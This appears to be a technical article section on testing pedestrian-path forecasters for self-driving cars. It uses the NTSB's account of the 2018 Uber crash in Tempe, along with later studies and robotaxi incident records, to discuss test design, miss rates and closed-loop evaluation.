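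The experiments gave different results on whether forecasts need to be steady over time. Bouzidi and colleagues found that steadiness mattered for their simpler planner, while Tran and colleagues found only a weak relation for both of theirs. The planners work differently, so both results may be right. Neither group reports results for pedestrians separately or tests a model that chooses among named actions, so the experiments can't show which formulation is safer for pedestrians.

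The choice of pedestrian model can also change the result. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* tested a new model in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, over 10,000 crossings. Cars hit the new pedestrian in 7.5% of crossings and CARLA's standard pedestrian in 23.3% under the same conditions. Even the lower rate is well above the rate on real streets. In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026), the standard pedestrian walked mostly straight ahead and barely responded to an approaching car. A predictor that assumes constant velocity would look unusually good against such a pedestrian. A developer should therefore repeat any closed-loop comparison with a second pedestrian model before choosing between predictors.

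## Testing a predictor for dangerous errors

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo XC90 test car running software from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator was in the driver's seat. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, but the car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s). The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the path the software predicted for her, so the crash is a good guide to the errors a test has to catch.

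### Four labels and their goals

Uber's software gave every detected object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label determined which goals the object could have. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, though the software could predict the person's path from their observed movement if it kept labelling them a pedestrian.

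The software predicted paths from the goal and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using those earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Main reason for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still | No earlier positions, and no goal for this label |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still | Earlier positions dropped |
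| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's | Goal for a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane | Both problems in turn |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still | Earlier positions dropped |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Goal for a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | No goal for this label |
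| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | Goal for a bicycle |

The software made the left-lane predictions because it could choose only from a fixed list of labels and goals. The list had no road-crossing goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, so when the software gave one of those labels to a person walking across the lanes, it predicted travel along them. The correct label would have helped only partly, because the software had no crossing goal for a pedestrian at that spot either. A nine-move model has the same weakness when a person makes a move that is not one of the nine.

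When the label had just changed to vehicle or bicycle, the "standing still" predictions came from the path estimate. Each new label left the software with a single position, which isn't enough to estimate speed or direction.

A rough calculation shows how much the lost positions mattered. The woman was about 3 m from the kerb of the central median 5.6 s before impact, and about 6 m from it at 3.9 s, when she had just entered the left lane. At that speed, about 1.8 m/s, she would be 12.9 m from the kerb at impact, inside the car's lane, which ran from about 10.2 to 14.3 m. A constant-velocity forecast with an unbroken track would therefore have predicted the conflict 3.9 s ahead, when the car was 74 m away. With the 0.3 s delay from the kerb example, gentle braking at 3 m/s² would have stopped the car in 73 m.

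Instead, at 1.5 s, the software predicted that she would stay where she was and planned to pass on her right, the side she was walking toward. The emergency alarm came at 1.2 s because she was in the car's lane by then. The software still had not recognised that she was crossing.

The crash is poor evidence for preferring coordinates to actions, or the reverse, because both methods had faults. The list of goals didn't include crossing away from a crosswalk, and the coordinate estimate failed because the system discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. Uber later added the missing goal and made the system keep earlier positions after a label change. It then ran the crash data through software from September 2018, and told the NTSB that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 s before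 it. That version contained other changes too, so the result doesn't show how much each correction contributed.

### The brakes, the operator and the company

When the alarm came 1.2 s before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than the software's limit of 7 m/s². The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of the alarm would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but the software also limited how quickly braking could build up and would have needed 1.4 s to reach that level.

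Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while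 impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and Uber rarely checked the video from inside the cars. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber trained operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software had no goal to assign to them. Running the operators' training scenarios through the forecaster could have exposed this gap.

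### Choosing the encounters

A developer should start the test with encounters in which a wrong forecast could matter. One group is encounters in which the pedestrian was in or near the car's path at the time the car would have arrived if it had kept its speed. The developer has to use this hypothetical arrival time because the driver in the recording may have braked.

Time to collision can help find these encounters, but it misses people standing at the kerb. The developer should therefore add everyone standing close to the road when a car is near enough to have trouble stopping. This group must include people who stay put, because the developer needs them to measure false alarms.

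The forecasts should also reach far enough ahead to leave time for gentle braking. Vinkestijn and You calculate that a surprised human driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 s to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h, assuming the braking that regulations require of new cars. An automated car may react sooner, but a test that covers only the last second or two leaves out the time when gentle braking would still work. Testing longer forecasts requires longer recordings, which are scarce. In Vinkestijn and You's tests on PIE, the number of usable windows fell from 694 for 1 s forecasts to 508 for 4 s forecasts.

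### Splitting by street and by person

The test streets should not appear in the training data, and all the samples from one person should be in the same set. Otherwise the model can score well by learning the usual routes at one junction, or because some test samples are nearly identical to training samples.

The intersection study by Avineri and colleagues has 59,095 test samples, all recorded at one junction in Aachen, Germany, but they come from at most about 420 pedestrian tracks. The recordings contain 2,099 tracks, and the researchers put a random fifth of the usable ones into the test set. That is an average of at least 140 overlapping samples per track, with neighbouring samples a fifth of a second apart. Because samples from the same person are not independent, the margin of error should come from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole people rather than individual samples.

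The split by track tests the model on new tracks but not at a new junction. A new junction can be a much harder test, as Vinkestijn and You found when they moved crossing classifiers from the PIE dataset to JAAD.

### Misses at a fixed rate of false alarms

Any forecaster can catch more conflicts by raising more alarms. To compare two forecasters fairly, the developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5% of the encounters without a conflict, and sets each forecaster's threshold to meet that rate on a separate set of streets. The developer then counts the missed conflicts on the test streets and checks that the false-alarm rate still holds there.

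For a crossing classifier, the threshold applies to the crossing probability. For a coordinate distribution or a grid, it applies to the probability that the person will be in the car's strip. A model that outputs a single point gives no probability to compare with a threshold, but the developer can widen the strip until the false-alarm rate matches.

A predictor can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of the people who cross. Vinkestijn and You retrained ViCross, a vision-language model, for longer horizons and tested it on JAAD. Its predictions 4 s ahead were right 70% of the time, although it almost never predicted a crossing, because 66% of the test windows showed people who didn't cross.

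Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If one in 500 people at the kerb steps out, a 5% rate produces about 25 for every real conflict. Some will slow the car only slightly, but others may cause hard braking. In the Zoox inquiry described earlier, NHTSA found that the cars' hard braking had contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries.

The number of conflicts limits what the test can prove. If a model misses none of n independent conflicts, the highest miss rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

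(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n.

To show that the model misses fewer than 1% of conflicts, a developer needs to test it on about 300 conflicts with no misses. A perfect score on 20 conflicts is compatible with a true miss rate of 14%.

### Weighting errors by time to collision

A weighted displacement error makes mistakes count for more when a collision could be close:

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

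where eᵢ is the error in encounter i and the weight wᵢ rises as the time to collision falls. For people standing still, the developer can use the time the car needs to reach the line along which they would cross. In the kerb example this is 2.9 s, whether or not the pedestrian steps out.

Suppose models A and B forecast the same 1,000 encounters, and the pedestrian steps into the car's strip (a conflict) in 20 of them. Both models raise false alarms in 49 of the other 980, or 5%. As in the kerb example, a missed conflict or a false alarm gives a final error of 4.0 m. A correctly predicted conflict gives an error of 0.5 m. In the remaining 931 encounters, A's error is 0.20 m and B's is 0.35 m.

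The car is within 3 s of the pedestrian in 100 of the encounters, including the 20 conflicts. Four of the other 80 are false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average final error | 0.43 m | 0.54 m |
| Conflicts missed | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| False alarms | 49 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Average error, the 100 near encounters counted 5 times | 0.55 m | 0.57 m |
| Average error, the 100 near encounters counted 10 times | 0.62 m | 0.58 m |

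Model A has a 20% lower average error but misses four times as many conflicts. Its average is lower because its small advantage in hundreds of easy encounters outweighs the error from nine additional misses.

Weighting reverses the ranking only if the near encounters count more than about 6.4 times as much as the others. A developer could therefore determine the ranking by choosing the weight. The weights should be fixed before anyone sees the results, and the report should give the number of missed conflicts separately. It should also give a margin of error, since three misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate from 3% to 38%.

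### Penalising large errors at one junction

In their September 2026 study, Avineri and colleagues address safety differently, by using time to collision as an input and giving large errors extra weight in training, whether or not a car is near.

The researchers used 242 minutes of drone recordings of a four-way junction without traffic lights. Some of their models received only the pedestrian's positions. Others also received the time to collision with up to nine vehicles and whether the pedestrian was in one of four hand-drawn crossing zones. One zone was a zebra crossing, and the other three were places where people crossed informally.

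The new loss is squared error, multiplied by 1.2 whenever the error in either coordinate exceeds 1 m. The table compares it with ordinary squared error.

| Inputs | Training loss | ADE | FDE | Samples with ADE above 1 m | Samples with FDE above 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Squared error | 0.210 m | 0.550 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions | Weighted | 0.190 m | 0.503 m | 161 | 6,033 |
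| Positions, time to collision, zones | Squared error | 0.205 m | 0.545 m | 213 | 7,271 |
| Positions, time to collision, zones | Weighted | 0.184 m | 0.491 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The best model had 57% fewer samples with an average error above 1 m than the first model, although its ADE was only 12% lower. The researchers are right that averages can hide such differences. Changing the loss lowered ADE by about 2 cm with either set of inputs, while adding the extra inputs lowered it by about half a centimetre.

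Part of the gain may come from longer training. The researchers trained the squared-error models for 40 passes through the data but don't report the number for the final weighted models. After a preliminary run of 20 passes, the weighted model with all the inputs had an ADE above 1 m on 355 samples, compared with 107 for the final version. The researchers also describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have tuned the loss on the test data.

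Feeding the extra inputs directly into a plain LSTM made its predictions worse, raising its ADE to 1.56 m. The better model first compresses these inputs into a few numbers. One possible reason the plain LSTM did worse is that the researchers filled the slots for absent vehicles with zeros, and a time to collision of zero also means a crash is happening now.

The study doesn't show whether the better model misses fewer conflicts. It counts an error of 1 m along the pavement the same as an error of 1 m toward a car, and it gives no separate results for encounters with a short time to collision. Even the best model misplaced the pedestrian by more than 1 m at the end of the horizon in 9.6% of samples. Since the researchers already calculate time to collision for every sample, they could rescore the same forecasts by how close each encounter came to a crash.

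### Runs, reversals and falls

Recordings contain few people who run, turn back or fall in front of a car, so developers have to create these cases. They can edit recorded tracks, simulate new ones or use dummies on a closed course. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, reproduced the Tempe crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo XC90 with its emergency braking switched on either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, according to the NTSB.

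Timing determines which edited tracks are dangerous. In the kerb example, a pedestrian who runs into the road at once at 3 m/s leaves the car's strip before the car arrives, but one who starts running 1.4 to 2.0 s later is in the strip when the front of the car reaches it. Hard braking can stop the car only if it starts by about 1.4 s, so braking in response to the run is too late. A test of this case should check whether the forecast assigned any probability to running before it began, and whether the car had already slowed down.

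A predictor should be tested separately on pedestrians who turn back. Someone 5 m from the kerb has just left the strip, and a constant-velocity forecast predicts that they will keep moving safely away. If they turn round and walk back at 1.4 m/s, they re-enter the strip in under 0.4 s.

Falls test the tracker as well as the forecaster, because someone on the ground looks different and may be hard for the sensors to see. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The company said in a statement reported by Carrier Management (2025) that the robotaxi started to move, then stopped without touching the rider again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox said that a stationary or very slow car could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. A forecaster can't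 correct this if the tracker has already deleted the person, so the developer should test the two together and require the software to keep tracking someone who has just disappeared from view at close range.

### Broken tracks

Testing on clean tracks would have missed the fault in Uber's software, because the label would never have changed. The developer should use tracks from the car's own detector, as Jain's and Zabolotnii's groups did in the studies described earlier, and deliberately damage some of them. Useful changes include altering the label for one frame, deleting several frames and giving the same person a new identity. None of these affects where the person is going, so a sound forecaster should at most widen the spread of its predictions.

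Losing the earlier positions makes speed estimates less accurate for some time afterward, because an accurate estimate needs positions spread over a longer interval. Suppose each measured position is off by about 10 cm in the direction of travel, independently of the others. Two positions 0.2 s apart then give a speed with a typical error of 0.7 m/s, half of normal walking speed. With positions 1.4 s apart, the typical error is 0.1 m/s. A tracker that starts again every second never reaches that precision, even if it detects the person in every frame.

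### Running the planner in the loop

The last test runs the car's full driving software in a closed loop. In the Tempe crash, a test of the forecaster alone could have counted the alarm 1.2 s before impact as a late success. The car still hit the pedestrian at 39 mph because the software delayed and limited braking.

Volvo's simulation offers a simple test design. It started from the recorded crash and varied the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle, which shows whether a good result depends on one exact path. But every simulated pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed, so a developer should add pedestrians who stop, run or turn back, and some who react to the car.

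The results should include impact speeds as well as collisions, because a crash at 39 mph is much more dangerous than one at 10 mph. They should also include hard braking when no conflict existed. Comparisons between two forecasters must use the same planner with the same braking limits.

### What the robotaxi record can settle

Official records of recent robotaxi incidents rarely describe the software's forecast. An exception is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), in which Zoox said that at speeds above 40 mph its software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" about vehicles pulling out of driveways from the side, including ones that creep forward and then stop. This sounds like a calibration error, but the problem doesn't involve pedestrians, and Zoox didn't specify in its description whether the software predicted positions or actions.

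For the Santa Monica crash described at the start, Waymo has said when its car detected the girl and how much it slowed down, but not where the software expected her to go. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports a dispute from August 2026 about a two-year-old who fell on a San Francisco crosswalk as a Waymo car began to move off from a stop sign. Her father pushed a stroller between them and said the car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Waymo said the car had detected the pedestrians and had already stopped before he pushed the stroller there. Neither account includes the software's forecast.

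The crash reports that companies send to NHTSA also leave out predictions. In a July 2026 report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, Waymo describes how a human-driven car hit a cyclist, whose bicycle was then thrown against a stationary Waymo car. The report gives only the vehicles' movements, the injuries and whether the automated system was on. The public record therefore isn't enough to determine whether coordinate regression or action selection was at fault in any of these pedestrian incidents. To find out, investigators would need the logged forecasts, with their probabilities, from several seconds before each event.

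### Testing rules after Tempe

When the NTSB completed its Tempe investigation in November 2019, no US federal standard required a test of pedestrian forecasts. NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving or automatic emergency braking, and it had not proposed a minimum performance test for automated driving. Its guidance listed 12 safety topics for developers to consider, including detecting and responding to objects and events. Safety reports were voluntary, and the guidance included no way for developers to judge whether their safety processes were good enough.

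Arizona required companies testing with a person in the car to follow existing laws and transport regulations, but set no further safety requirements for the automated system. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the safety reports compulsory and evaluate them. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review a company's plan for managing crash risk before allowing tests.

Consumer tests already covered how cars respond to pedestrians. Euro NCAP, a European vehicle-safety programme, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 could avoid hitting an adult crossing the road at speeds of up to 60 km/h. But a car can pass such a test by reacting to a dummy that is already moving, without predicting that a standing pedestrian will start to walk.

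Since 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required companies to report certain crashes, but these reports don't test the forecaster. Before a launch, a developer should check whether the current rules in each market require testing the forecast itself or only whether the car avoids a collision.
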